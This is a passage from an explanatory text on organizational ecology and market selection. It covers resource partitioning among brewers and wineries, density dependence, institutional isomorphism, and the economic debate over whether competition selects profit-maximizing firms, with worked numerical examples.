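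The survivors are larger than before, but together they may cover less of the market. Suppose we arrange beers on a scale from 0 (very light) to 100 (very strong), and the number of drinkers falls in a straight line from a peak at 50 to zero at each end. Four large brewers centered on 25, 42, 58 and 75 each appeal to drinkers within 15 points, so together they cover 10 to 90. Then two close, and the other two expand their reach to 20 points but move to 45 and 55, where there are more drinkers. They now cover only 25 to 75, and the share of drinkers that no large brewer serves rises from 4 percent to 25 percent.

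Small specialists can survive by serving those customers without competing with the large firms. Carroll's model therefore predicts that as a few firms come to dominate a market, the death rate of generalists rises and that of specialists falls. It also predicts that fewer generalists and more specialists will be founded.

Carroll first tested the model on newspapers in seven American metropolitan areas between 1800 and 1975. A general daily is written for the whole city, while a specialist paper serves a group such as one immigrant community or one trade. Newspapers suit the model because writing and typesetting a story costs the same however many copies the publisher sells. The industry became extremely concentrated. More than 500 American cities had competing dailies in 1923, but only about 50 did by 1980. Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes (2004), in *Relationship between legitimation, competition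 and organizational death*, list Carroll's result for death rates as positive and statistically significant.

### Brewing and wine

Beer became the best-known case. The management scholar Michael Porter had used the industry as a typical example of how economies of scale keep newcomers out. In 1983 only 43 firms brewed beer in the United States. By the middle of 2000 there were more than 1,400, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and almost all the newcomers were small craft brewers. The large firms had not weakened. Anheuser-Busch, the biggest, increased its share of domestic production from about 6 percent in 1950 to nearly 55 percent in 2001.

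Carroll and Swaminathan (2000) argued in *Why the microbrewery movement?* that the growth of the largest brewers had helped small ones. They analyzed foundings and exits among mass producers, microbreweries, brewpubs (which sell beer where they brew it) and contract brewers (which rent other firms' equipment). They expected more specialists to appear, and fewer to exit, as the market became more concentrated. Among firms competing on scale, they expected those much smaller than their largest rivals to exit more often. They found strong support for their account.

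Unserved tastes only partly explain the growth of microbreweries. Large brewers tried to meet the demand with specialty beers, some of which were as good as the microbreweries' and more consistent, but the small firms kept multiplying. Many drinkers wanted beer from a small, independent brewer, which a large firm could not supply however well it brewed. Some large firms hid their connection to their specialty labels, and craft brewers tried to expose it. In Hong Kong, where people associated home brewing with uneven quality and poor hygiene, small producers lacked this appeal.

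Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan (2002), in *Organizational processes of resource partitioning*, distinguish four mechanisms: a position away from the center of the market, products customized for the buyer, buyers' dislike of mass production, and buying for status. Having four mechanisms lets the theory fit more industries but also makes it harder to refute, because a researcher can usually find one of them wherever small firms flourish.

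Other changes could also explain the brewing figures. The number of small brewers rose along with concentration, but incomes and interest in foreign food rose over the same decades. Congress legalized home brewing in 1978, which gave future founders an inexpensive way to learn, and states then began to permit brewpubs. Any of these changes could have produced new breweries even if the large ones had stayed as they were.

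The wine industry followed a similar path. The number of American wineries fell from 989 in 1940 to 330 in 1967, then rose to 1,327 in 1990. Over the whole period, the four largest firms increased their share of the industry's capacity from 23 to 52.4 percent. The 1990 total included 1,140 farm wineries, small producers that typically make wine from named grape varieties and often from a single vineyard.

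The wine industry also provides evidence on selection and adaptation. The sociologist Amos Hawley argued in 1950 that firms that lose the competition for a market move into neighboring ones. In Carroll's model they die, and new organizations of another kind fill the space they leave. Swaminathan found no record of a mass producer that became a farm winery. Mass producers failed or sold themselves to another firm, and most farm wineries were new firms. However, several states capped farm winery production, so the law blocked some of the conversions Hawley would have expected.

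Farm wineries at the edges of the market still faced some risk. They did worse when they lost the features customers associated with them, such as small size and their own vineyards. They also did worse when mass producers established themselves at both the center and the edges of the market, which some tried to do by adding brands and advertising heavily.

Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes list ten tests of the model's predictions about death rates. All but one, an early study of brewpubs, went in the expected direction, and eight of those nine results were statistically significant. This is a good record, though three of the ten tests come from a single article about brewing.

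### When the two theories disagree

In a concentrated market that suffers long, deep slumps, niche-width theory predicts that the slumps should favor generalists, while resource partitioning predicts that the concentration should favor specialists. Niche-width theory addresses which of the two forms does better in a given environment, whereas in Carroll's resource-partitioning model both can last because they stop competing for the same customers.

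The two accounts are compatible if each describes a different influence on the death rate. Dobrev, Kim and Hannan (2001) combined them in *Dynamics of Niche Width and Resource Partitioning*, a study of car makers in France, Germany and Great Britain. They proposed that a wide niche lets a firm spread its risks and produce on a large scale, but exposes it to intense competition.

Suppose that slumps add 0.08 to a specialist's yearly death rate and 0.02 to a generalist's, regardless of competition. While the market has many middling generalists, competition adds 0.06 for specialists and 0.03 for generalists. Once the generalists crowd into the center, competition adds 0.01 for specialists and 0.08 for generalists.

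| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Many generalists, spread across the market | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Few generalists, competing for the center | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The slumps are equally bad in both rows, yet the specialist's death rate goes from nearly three times the generalist's to slightly below it. If the slumps were worse, the generalist would still have the lower death rate. So researchers can't use either theory to predict which form selection will favor until they measure both the variation in demand and the competition.

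Part of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of specialists and generalists. Freeman and Hannan classified restaurants by the length of their menus, while Carroll's generalists are firms that aim at the bulk of the market. A giant brewery that sells one mild lager to almost everybody would be a specialist under Freeman and Hannan's definition but a generalist under Carroll's.

### How numbers first help and then hurt

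In both theories, an organization's chances of survival depend on what kind it is. They also depend on how many others of its kind exist. Hannan proposed in 1986 that this number, called density, has two opposite effects.

The first few organizations of a new form struggle because people do not understand them. The founder of an early life insurance company, for example, had to convince customers that paying a stranger every year would one day support their widows. Each additional company makes the idea more familiar, until people take it for granted. Sociologists call this acceptance legitimacy. The tenth company adds a good deal of it, but the five-hundredth adds hardly any. Legitimacy can also encourage organizations to resemble one another.

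A new company adds more competition when there are already many others. One more makes little difference to ten companies, but where there are already five hundred, it competes with many of them for the same customers, staff and money. As numbers grow, the gain from legitimacy shrinks while the harm from competition increases. Foundings should therefore become more frequent at first and then less frequent, while death rates should fall and then rise.

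The founding rate at density *N*, relative to what it would be with no organizations at all, is

exp(*a*·*N* − *b*·*N*²)

Here *a* represents legitimacy and *b* competition, and both are positive. An additional organization changes the expression in brackets by about *a* − 2*bN*. The rate is highest where this change is zero, at *N* = *a*/(2*b*).

With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.00005, the founding rate peaks at 0.02/0.0001 = 200 organizations. The expression in brackets is then 4 − 2 = 2, so the founding rate is e², or about 7.4, times its initial value. The multiplier for death rates has the opposite signs, exp(−*c*·*N* + *d*·*N*²), and is lowest at *N* = *c*/(2*d*). The table uses *c* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.000025, with an initial rate of two foundings a year and an initial death rate of 0.10.

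| Organizations | Foundings a year | Yearly death rate | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.091 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 0.047 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 14.8 | 0.037 | 7.4 |
| 300 | 9.0 | 0.047 | 14.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.100 | 40.0 |

This population grows slowly at first, then quickly, and stops growing at about 272 organizations, where foundings equal deaths. It grows past the density that is best for its members because founders keep arriving as long as there is some chance of success.

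The formula cannot reproduce the history of American wineries, whose number fell by two-thirds and then quadrupled. With *a* and *b* fixed, a population approaches its limit and stays there. Hannan suggested in 1997 that the model fits a population's early years better than its later ones, because legitimacy and competition depend less and less on the current number of organizations. Resource partitioning can explain some of the later changes, since it allows a few large firms to crowd out their rivals and specialists to bring the total back up.

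### Which competitors matter

A count of organizations gives a small local brewery the same weight as Anheuser-Busch, and treats two hotels at opposite ends of Manhattan as if they competed as much as two next door to each other. Joel Baum and Stephen Mezias found that Manhattan hotels competed more intensely the closer they were in location, size and price. Baum and Singh found that a Toronto day care center was more likely to close when many others had a similar niche, but that centers with a different niche could help it survive, perhaps because they served complementary needs.

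William Barnett and Terry Amburgey proposed weighting each organization by its size, assuming that large ones use more resources and threaten their rivals more. The results were inconsistent. Baum and Mezias found that death rates among Manhattan hotels were higher when the hotels' total size was greater, but Paul Ingram and Baum found the opposite for Manhattan hotels over nearly the same period. Barnett later argued that large firms often survive despite being weak competitors. Their size may protect them from the consequences of poor performance. If so, they threaten smaller rivals less than the theory assumed.

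Later studies mostly confirmed Carroll and Hannan's finding that crowding at founding does lasting harm. Of the 34 tests that Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes list, only two significantly favored the opposite result. In 1996, Swaminathan tested two possible explanations for the harm, using data on American breweries and Argentine newspapers. He found that scarce resources at founding raised the death rate only at first, while being pushed into a poor part of the market did permanent damage, probably because a firm can build skills more easily than it can change its position. The craft brewers' success is consistent with this finding, since they entered parts of the market that large firms had left open.

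### Whether density measures legitimacy

Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes reviewed 71 tests of how density affects death rates. Only eight significantly contradict the model, but about twelve more failed to support it, though their results were not statistically significant. Many of the tests reuse the same populations; American labor unions, for example, appear five times.

Defenders attribute many of the failures to a lack of data from the early years. If the records begin when a form is already familiar, researchers can observe only competition. This applies to the voluntary organizations in Toronto, whose records start in 1970, and to a study of Californian wineries that lacked the first years after Prohibition. Singh and Lumsden think the explanation is partly right, but they point out that studies of telephone companies had some early data and still found only competition. Missing years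 also cannot explain why some studies failed to find even the effect of competition at high density.

Lynne Zucker raised a more basic objection in 1989, that the researchers had never observed legitimacy. They had counted organizations, found that death rates fell as the count rose, and attributed the fall to growing acceptance. Death rates would also fall if early firms trained workers whom later ones could hire, or if suppliers began to make the right equipment. Baum and Walter Powell argued in 1995 for a fuller account of how governments and other institutions confer legitimacy.

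Hannan and Carroll answered that their theory treats density as one cause of legitimacy rather than a measure of it, since people get used to a form by encountering more examples of it. There are no surveys of what Americans thought of labor unions in 1840, so researchers have to test the theory by its consequences. This reasonably answers the complaint about measurement, but it does not rule out other causes with the same consequences.

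Geography can help separate some of these explanations. Ideas cross borders more easily than customers do, so legitimacy should depend on the number of organizations over a wider area than competition does. Hannan and his colleagues reported this pattern in 1995. It is harder to explain by a local supply of trained workers, but the supply of equipment could still explain it, because equipment suppliers may also sell abroad.

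Baum and Christine Oliver looked for more direct evidence of acceptance by counting the ties between Toronto's day care centers and important institutions. They found that centers with such ties survived longer. The ties may have brought money as well as acceptance, so this measure is also ambiguous.

Two later meta-analyses suggest that the number of organizations matters but is, as Zucker argued, an incomplete guide to acceptance. In *Organizational form emergence*, Bogaert, Boone and colleagues (2016) found that the effect of density attributed to legitimacy is positive on average but varies widely between populations. It tends to be stronger for foundings in manufacturing and in for-profit industries. They suggest that people accept a form more readily if it has simple goals and a tangible product. Lander and Heugens (2017) argue that density explains foundings and failures better when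 researchers also include institutional variables.

### Whether hidden differences produce the curve

Trond Petersen and Kenneth Koput argued in 1991 that death rates could fall as a population grows even if legitimacy had no effect. Frail firms die early, so robust firms can make up a larger share of the population as it grows. These early deaths also complicate research on age.

Suppose 20 new firms open every year. Half are frail, with an annual death rate of 0.30, and half are robust, with a rate of 0.03. After one year there are about 18 firms, with an average death rate of 0.16. After twenty years there are about 184, and the average has fallen to 0.08. Someone who plotted the average death rate against density would see the decline that the theory attributes to legitimacy, even though no firm's own death rate has changed.

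In this example, a researcher could avoid the mistake by comparing firms of the same age, because the mix of frail and robust firms at age five is the same in every year. That would not be enough if the kind of people founding firms had changed. The first founders in an industry may be amateurs, and later founders may have more experience and money. Five-year-old firms would then be more robust in later years, when density is also higher.

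Hannan, Barron and Carroll defended the original interpretation in *On the Interpretation of Density Dependence in Rates of Organizational Mortality* (1991). The best evidence for it comes from founding rates. Hidden frailty can change the average death rate of existing organizations, but it cannot make people start more of them. In the example, the founding rate stays at 20 a year however large the population becomes. Singh and Lumsden thought there was strong evidence that real founding rates rise with density and then fall.

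Founding rates have other possible causes. If more people want cars every year, entrepreneurs will start more car companies while the number of existing companies is also rising. Entrepreneurs may also copy recent entrants because they see those companies as a sign of easy profits, whether or not the public has accepted the new form. Some industries do not show the expected pattern. *Analyzing Unexpected Density Dependence Effects on Organizational Births*, a 1994 study of life insurance in New York between 1842 and 1904, lists six possible reasons for such results and notes that researchers had tested only a few of them. To separate legitimacy from growing demand, researchers would need yearly customer figures from an industry's first years, when hardly anyone was collecting them.

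## Why organizations in one field come to look alike

Entrepreneurs who copy recent entrants tend to start organizations that resemble existing ones. Older organizations in the same line of work often resemble one another too. Two American hospitals a thousand miles apart probably have much the same departments, job titles and committees, even though they have never competed for patients. Sociologists use the term isomorphism for the growing similarity of organizations that face the same environment.

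Hannan and Freeman asked in 1977 why there are so many kinds of organizations. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), asked why there are so few kinds. Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, call this contrast illusory. Both questions are about how much organizations differ, from every one being unique to all being identical, and an explanation of one extreme must also explain the other. Ecologists and institutionalists disagree more about how organizations become similar.

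### Similarity through deaths

In the ecological explanation, organizations poorly suited to their environment die, and the survivors resemble each other. Hannan and Freeman expected similarity within each niche and variety across niches, because different environments favor different forms. Oyster bars, for example, may come to resemble each other without coming to resemble diners.

### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

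DiMaggio and Powell argue that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the force that makes organizations more bureaucratic. They study fields rather than populations. A field includes the organizations that provide a service, along with their regulators, suppliers and funders. They argue that once a field has formed, leaders who try to change their organizations make them more alike.

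DiMaggio and Powell describe three mechanisms that make organizations in a field more alike. Coercive isomorphism comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. If a government gives grants only to charities that keep their accounts in a certain format, every charity that wants a grant will use that format. Mimetic isomorphism is a response to uncertainty. Leaders who do not know what works copy an organization that seems successful. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. Hospital managers who took the same courses and read the same journals are likely to choose the same solutions wherever they work.

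All of these mechanisms can work even if no organization dies and the new structure is no more efficient than the old one. DiMaggio and Powell wanted to explain similarity among organizations without treating it as a result of market pressure. They did not claim that organizations converge more often than they diverge, as Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*.

It can be hard to tell which mechanism is at work. Haveman and David describe how American employers responded to laws against employment discrimination. The laws were open to interpretation, so firms tried new rules and offices to show that they complied. Personnel managers and labor lawyers promoted the solutions that strengthened their own position. Court rulings then showed that formal, merit-based rules for hiring and promotion were enough, and those rules spread widely. The pressure came from the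 law, but professionals shaped the response, and firms that acted late could copy the others.

### Structures adopted for show

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) had already explained why an organization might adopt a structure that does not help its work. Organizations base much of their formal structure on what the surrounding society expects. People expect a responsible manufacturer to have a safety department, for example, and a hospital to have a surgical one. Meyer and Rowan call such expectations myths because people take them for granted without checking whether the structure improves results.

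An organization may be accused of negligence if it ignores these expectations, so meeting them helps it defend its conduct. A No Smoking sign helps protect a building's owner from such accusations even if nobody enforces it. An economic forecast that nobody reads may reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite the forecast as proof that they were prudent. Similarly, an organization can be accountable in Hannan and Freeman's sense without giving an honest account.

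Following the expected rules can interfere with an organization's work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations cope by decoupling, or keeping their formal structure separate from their daily activities. A school can show the authorities its certified teachers and approved curriculum while letting teachers run their classrooms as they like. Close inspection would expose the gap, so everyone relies on confidence and good faith instead. Two schools with identical organization charts may therefore teach very differently.

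Conformity should matter most where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, and a court can find it defective, but as Meyer and Rowan note, legal action cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. They therefore place organizations on a continuum, from those whose success depends on efficiency to those whose survival depends on public confidence that they are doing things properly. Some of the latter keep their support almost regardless of results. A defense contractor, for example, may be paid for following the agreed procedures even if the weapon does not work.

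Decoupling also helps reconcile this kind of change with structural inertia. The number of departments is a peripheral feature, so a hospital could add every department its funders expect and still have the same goals, authority, technology and patients. Organizations may therefore grow more alike on paper while their core features stay just as different.

### What would separate the explanations

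Suppose half of a country's 1,000 hospitals have a quality department, and twenty years later 85 percent of the country's hospitals have one. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Yearly death rate with the department | Yearly death rate without it | Existing hospitals that add it | New hospitals | Share with the department after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 2% | 10% | None | None | 85% |
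| Change in existing hospitals | 0% | 0% | 6% a year of those without it | None | 85% |
| Copying by founders | 6% | 6% | None | One with the department replaces each hospital that closes | 85% |

The shares of hospitals with a department at the beginning and at the end are not enough to tell these cases apart. Records of each hospital would identify the second case, because they would show that no hospital closed, so selection among hospitals cannot have contributed.

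The third case is easier to mistake for selection because all of the change comes through deaths and foundings, as an ecologist would expect. But the department does not help any hospital survive. It spreads because founders copy the prevailing model or because the law requires new hospitals to have the department. To show that selection favored it, researchers must therefore compare the death rates of hospitals with and without it, not just count how many existing hospitals changed.

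If organizations grow more alike without any of them dying, that does not prove DiMaggio and Powell right either, because each hospital, for example, may have found out for itself that a quality department saves lives. But their account also predicts where similarity should grow, linking it to unclear goals, uncertain technology, professional staff and dependence on the same sources of money. Selection should produce similarity fastest where many organizations die and where a structure greatly affects their chances of survival. Public schools that all depend on one ministry are a good test, since hardly any of them close. If they become uniform faster than restaurants do, selection is unlikely to be the reason.

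### Practices that spread by imitation

City governments are also useful for this purpose because they almost never die. In 1983 Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published a study of civil service reform, in which American cities began to hire staff on merit instead of political loyalty. Haveman and David cite its finding that structures a state required spread faster than those it only encouraged. They also cite its finding that early adopters tended to have problems of control and coordination that the new structure might solve, but later adoption had much less to do with such problems.

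Tolbert and Zucker took the second finding as a sign that reform had become the accepted way to run a city. Deaths cannot explain its spread. Imitation might, but reform may also have become cheaper as more cities tried it, giving even cities with minor problems good reason to adopt it.

A study examined American hospitals that were introducing total quality management, a program for finding and correcting faults in everyday work. Late adopters were more likely than early ones to choose a standardized version over one customized to their own needs. This is what we would expect if they mainly wanted to be seen to have the program, although a standardized version may also have been better tested.

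In a 1993 article on savings and loan associations, Haveman found that associations were more likely to enter a new market if large and profitable ones were already active there. As the number of these successful associations grew, entry by others first rose through imitation, then fell as competition outweighed the attraction. Founding rates rise and fall with density in much the same way, but Haveman studied existing organizations that were changing what they did.

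Copying a profitable rival is often sensible, since an association unsure whether property lending would be profitable might learn a lot from one that had tried it. Haveman's result is therefore good evidence that associations followed successful examples, but only weakly suggests that they did so for appearances. It also doesn't show whether the imitators survived longer as a result.

### When selection rewards conformity

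Meyer and Rowan predicted that organizations that adopt socially approved structures gain legitimacy and resources, and so survive better, whether or not the structures make them more productive. If so, selection can favor conformity, and the two explanations overlap.

Suppose a quality department takes money from patient care, which adds 0.01 to a hospital's yearly closure rate, but also attracts funders, which subtracts 0.03. If hospitals without the department have a closure rate of 0.06, those with it have a rate of 0.04. If half the hospitals have the department at the start, 60 percent of those still open after twenty years will have it, even if no hospital changes and no new ones open. Selection will have spread a structure that makes hospitals worse at their work. If the funders lost interest, the closure rate of hospitals with the department would rise to 0.07, and selection would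 start to remove the department.

A hospital that has the department only on paper is even more likely to survive. If the empty department adds only 0.002 to the hospital's death rate and pleases the funders as much as a real one, the rate is 0.032. Selection could then make decoupling common even if nobody intended to deceive anyone. Meyer and Rowan give leaders a larger role, because they think leaders need to understand changing fashions and government programs to conform wisely.

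The reward for conforming may also grow as more organizations conform. Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that each organization that adopts an approved structure makes people take it more for granted. A hospital without a quality department attracts little notice when half the others lack one, but it looks negligent when nearly all have one. If the reward does grow this way, the structure that happened to be slightly more common at the start may win. Hospitals could then be alike within each of two countries but quite different between them, which would help explain both why there are so few kinds of organizations and why there are so many.

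Using data from 1971 to 1987, Baum and Oliver (1991) found that Toronto day care centers with ties to important institutions survived longer than those without them. This is the best-known evidence that selection rewards institutional support. The advantage increased with the intensity of competition, whereas a purely ecological account would lead us to expect strong competition to favor efficient centers.

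The size of the advantage also depended on which centers formed the ties and how legitimate the ties were. Haveman and David report that ties to powerful state bodies offset some of the extra danger that young and small centers faced. Ties to state and community institutions also reduced the harm centers suffered when they changed. Part of what ecologists call the liability of newness may therefore be a lack of institutional support, which some new organizations obtain much earlier than others.

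A center's tie to a public institution is different from its similarity to other centers. If an agency works only with centers that meet certain standards, it rewards conformity. But it may also choose centers that already look likely to last, in which case the tie is partly a sign of good prospects.

Research on newspapers supports the idea that survival can depend on something other than success in the market. Singh and Lumsden describe Glenn Carroll and Yangchung Paul Huo's 1986 study of a local newspaper industry. Political turmoil significantly affected how many papers opened and failed, but not their circulation. Customers, competitors and suppliers affected circulation more than foundings and failures. But turmoil is not a measure of conformity, so the study supports only part of Meyer and Rowan's argument.

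Singh, Tucker and Meinhard found that both favorable and unfavorable government programs influenced the founding and death rates of voluntary social service organizations in Toronto, and made existing organizations change their features more often. Singh and Lumsden knew of no earlier empirical study of the effect on existing organizations, although it is central to Meyer and Rowan's theory. More frequent change need not make organizations more alike, since they may change in different directions.

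Tucker, Singh and Meinhard (1990), in *Organizational Form, Population Dynamics, and Institutional Change*, examined the 451 voluntary social service organizations founded in Toronto between 1970 and 1982. Changes in government policy affected the founding of specialists, which worked in a single area, but had no significant effect on the founding of generalists. A new program can therefore change the mix of organizations in a field even if no existing organization responds to it.

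## Whether market selection makes firms behave as if they maximized profit

If a government program can change the mix of charities without any charity responding to it, a market might fill up with profitable firms even if no owner knows how to make a profit. Economists took up this possibility in the 1950s. Their textbooks assumed that firms maximize profit, but studies of how businesses made decisions gave the assumption little support. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman each argued that competition could still make the textbook predictions hold. Friedman claimed much more than Alchian did, though people often treat their arguments as one.

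### Success without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began with an owner who cannot foresee the results of a decision. Suppose a baker is choosing between two sites. One might earn anything from a loss of $20,000 to a profit of $120,000, and the other a profit between $20,000 and $60,000. The baker can prefer one range to the other, but can't choose by maximizing profit, because either site may turn out to earn more. The baker could choose the site with the higher average profit, but that would ignore the difference in risk.

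Alchian therefore looked at results rather than the owner's reasoning. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. A firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing.

Alchian showed how much selection can do alone by imagining thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Before long, only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the gas stations move to another road, the traffic moves there too, although no traveler has changed course.

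The same reasoning limits what we can learn by asking managers about their decisions. Suppose half the firms in an industry employ four workers per machine and the other half employ two. When wages rise, the first group's yearly death rate goes from 5 to 10 percent, while the second group's stays at 5. After ten years, the average among surviving firms has fallen from 3 workers per machine to about 2.7. Every manager could truthfully say that the firm had ignored wages, even though the industry had responded much as a textbook predicts.

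Alchian also used a coin-tossing game from the mathematician Émile Borel to show that long survival is weak evidence of skill. Two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years and, if the players' heirs take over, about a dozen after a thousand. As in Levinthal's random walk, these pairs last through luck, not skill. A century-old firm may also have survived by luck, and we can't judge how likely that is without knowing how many firms started and what risks they took.

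Alchian thought that real owners copy successful firms and experiment, rather than act at random. Because they copy imperfectly, they sometimes innovate by accident. When they experiment, small improvements can lead them to a dead end. Alchian compared such an owner to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without getting nearer to the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, owners cannot tell whether their last experiment helped.

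### Friedman's stronger claim

In a 1953 essay on method, Friedman argued that economists may treat firms as if they maximized their expected returns. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that the player calculates angles perfectly, although no player does. He reasoned that firms will prosper and expand if they happen to act as a well-informed maximizer would, and that other firms will lose resources. As-if maximization is behavior that matches profit maximization, whether or not anyone intends it.

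Competition can select the best of the existing firms without producing one that maximizes profit. Suppose the best possible bakery could make a loaf for $1.00, while the three bakeries in a town make one for $1.50, $1.40 and $1.30. Competition may close the first two. The survivor is then the best of the three, as Alchian's argument requires, but its costs are still 30 percent above the minimum. An economist could correctly predict that more expensive flour will favor bakeries that waste less of it, but still be quite wrong about the price of bread. Alchian warned against assuming that firms end up close to the best possible action.

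Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that strong competition eventually leaves only firms that come close to maximizing profit. But Blume and Easley point out in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that competition can select a maximizer only if one exists. If a bakery would maximize profit by making a one-dollar loaf, but no bakery in town makes one, competition can't select that bakery.

Friedman considered selection less important evidence for the profit-maximization hypothesis than the fact that economists had used the hypothesis many times without its predictions failing. The objections to his selection argument therefore remove one reason to believe that firms behave as if they maximized profit, but they do not show that firms fail to maximize it.

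### Penrose's objection to biology

In 1952, the economist Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked Alchian's use of biology. According to Levallois in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, Penrose argued that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common that an explanation of one partly explains the other. She thought natural selection failed this test because it leaves out human motives. Business owners deliberately look for profits, and she thought any theory of the firm had to include this search.

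Penrose also worried that talk of natural selection can make the growth of large firms seem natural and inevitable, which distracts people from questions of ethics and public policy. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to growing a fine rose by sacrificing the buds around it.

The objection about motives does not refute Alchian, who accepted that owners have purposes and argued only that the result does not depend on them. His argument also does not need biology, since the travelers and the wage example work without it. Penrose's objection about innovation is stronger. Calling a new production method a chance mutation does not explain why someone spent ten years trying to invent it. Late in life she viewed evolutionary economics more favorably, and Levallois reports that she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson she had revised her opinion.

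### What the selection argument needs

Sidney Winter accepted the comparison with evolution and worked out what it would require. *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964) grew out of a Yale dissertation that examined Friedman's claim in simple models of an industry. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions he had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes the work as an attempt to find the circumstances in which the market could select profit maximizers.

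As with any trait, selection can act on a firm's way of making decisions only if it lasts, even when managers leave. Profitable firms also have to grow. Suppose two bakeries start at the same size, one earning 10 percent a year on its capital and the other 5 percent. If both reinvest everything, the more profitable one has 80 percent of their combined capital after thirty years. But if its owner reinvests only a third of the profits and spends the rest, while the other bakery still reinvests everything, it has 38 percent.

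Finally, at least one firm has to maximize profit from the start and keep doing so when conditions change. A bakery whose fixed recipe happens to be ideal when butter is cheap is not maximizing in any general sense, and it may fail when butter becomes expensive.

Richard Nelson and Winter built a theory around the first requirement in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. The routines that make organizations slow to change also let them repeat successful behavior from year to year. In their models, a routine spreads because the firm using it earns more, reinvests its earnings and grows, or because other firms copy it. Firms can also search for better routines. This partly answers Penrose's complaint, because the new variants come from people trying to solve a problem.

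In one of these models, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so the same routine is the most profitable every year and firms that use it come to dominate. Friedman's hypothesis correctly describes the final state of that industry. But Nelson and Winter recognized that the most profitable routine may depend on market conditions. If bakeries with labor-saving ovens take over a town, demand for bakers may fall enough to lower wages and make the old ovens more profitable.

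### Maximizers can win without making the market efficient

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices change as firms grow and shrink. Firms in their main model can pay for production only from retained earnings. Under reasonable conditions, including that owners are equally patient, profit maximizers drive out the others, as Friedman expected. Survival depends on the return on investment multiplied by the owner's discount factor, which measures how much the owner values next year's consumption compared with this year's. A maximizer who turns $1.00 into $1.10 but has a discount factor of 0.90 scores 0.99. A less efficient owner who gets only $1.06 but has a discount factor of 0.95 scores 1.007, and eventually drives out the maximizer.

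Even if only profit-maximizing firms remain, the market may not behave as textbook theory predicts. Suppose ingredients cost $1 per loaf, and a town's bakeries spend all of each year's revenue on ingredients for the next year. Customers buy only slightly more bread when it gets cheaper, so selling *q* loaves brings in 10,000/*q* dollars. If the bakeries make 80 loaves, they earn $125 and make 125 loaves the next year. These bring in only $80, so the bakeries go back to 80 loaves, and the cycle repeats. Output never settles at 100 loaves, where revenue would just cover costs, even if no bakery wastes any flour. Blume and Easley found cycles of this kind, as well as irregular fluctuations, when prices responded strongly enough to output.

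Outside investors might correct this by lending to bakeries in poor years, so Blume and Easley added a capital market. If every investor judges firms correctly, nobody funds a firm that fails to maximize profit, and there are no such firms for selection to remove. If some investors judge wrongly, the firms they favor can survive for as long as those investors have money, so whether the market removes inefficient firms depends on whether it drives out the investors who fund them.

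### When markets select accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that the answer depends on what people can trade. Markets are complete if people can buy a claim on every possible future event, such as a contract that pays $1 if next year's harvest fails. In complete markets with equally patient investors, those with accurate beliefs eventually hold all the wealth.

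Suppose each year is good with a probability of 60 percent. One investor knows this, while an optimist believes the figure is 80 percent. They start with equal wealth, save the same share of it, and divide their savings between claims on good and bad years in proportion to their beliefs. A good year multiplies the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the other investor's by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. A bad year multiplies it by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. After six good years and four bad ones, the optimist has 0.35 times as much wealth as the other investor, or 26 percent of their combined wealth. After fifty years with the same proportion of good and bad years, the optimist has about half a percent.

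Patience can reverse this result too. If the optimist's discount factor is 0.98 and the accurate investor's is 0.87, the optimist saves enough more to win in the end. Attitudes toward risk do not affect who survives in these markets, even though they affect what people buy. Among investors who start out ignorant but learn from experience, the market favors those who consider the truth possible and have fewer alternatives to rule out.

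When markets lack contracts for some future events, investors with accurate beliefs can be driven out. Suppose optimists bid up the price of the only available asset. An investor who knows it is overpriced may sensibly save less and spend more now. The optimists save more and eventually hold most of the wealth, so the market has selected for saving rather than accuracy. Since real markets offer no contract for most future events, the complete-markets result gives only limited support to Friedman's argument.

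### Why firms that maximize payouts eventually fail

The optimist in the harvest example loses ground despite being richer than the rival after a single good year. Firms, too, can earn high returns without surviving long. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) studied firms whose earnings vary at random and which fail when their capital reaches zero. They defined profit as the expected value of all the firm's future payouts, discounted at the market rate of interest.

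A dollar kept in the firm protects it against future losses, but the owners have to wait for their money. When the firm has little capital, this protection is worth more to the owners than being paid now. Each additional dollar adds less protection, so beyond a certain level of capital the owners do better to take the money. A firm that maximizes profit therefore pays out nothing until its capital reaches that level, then pays out any excess.

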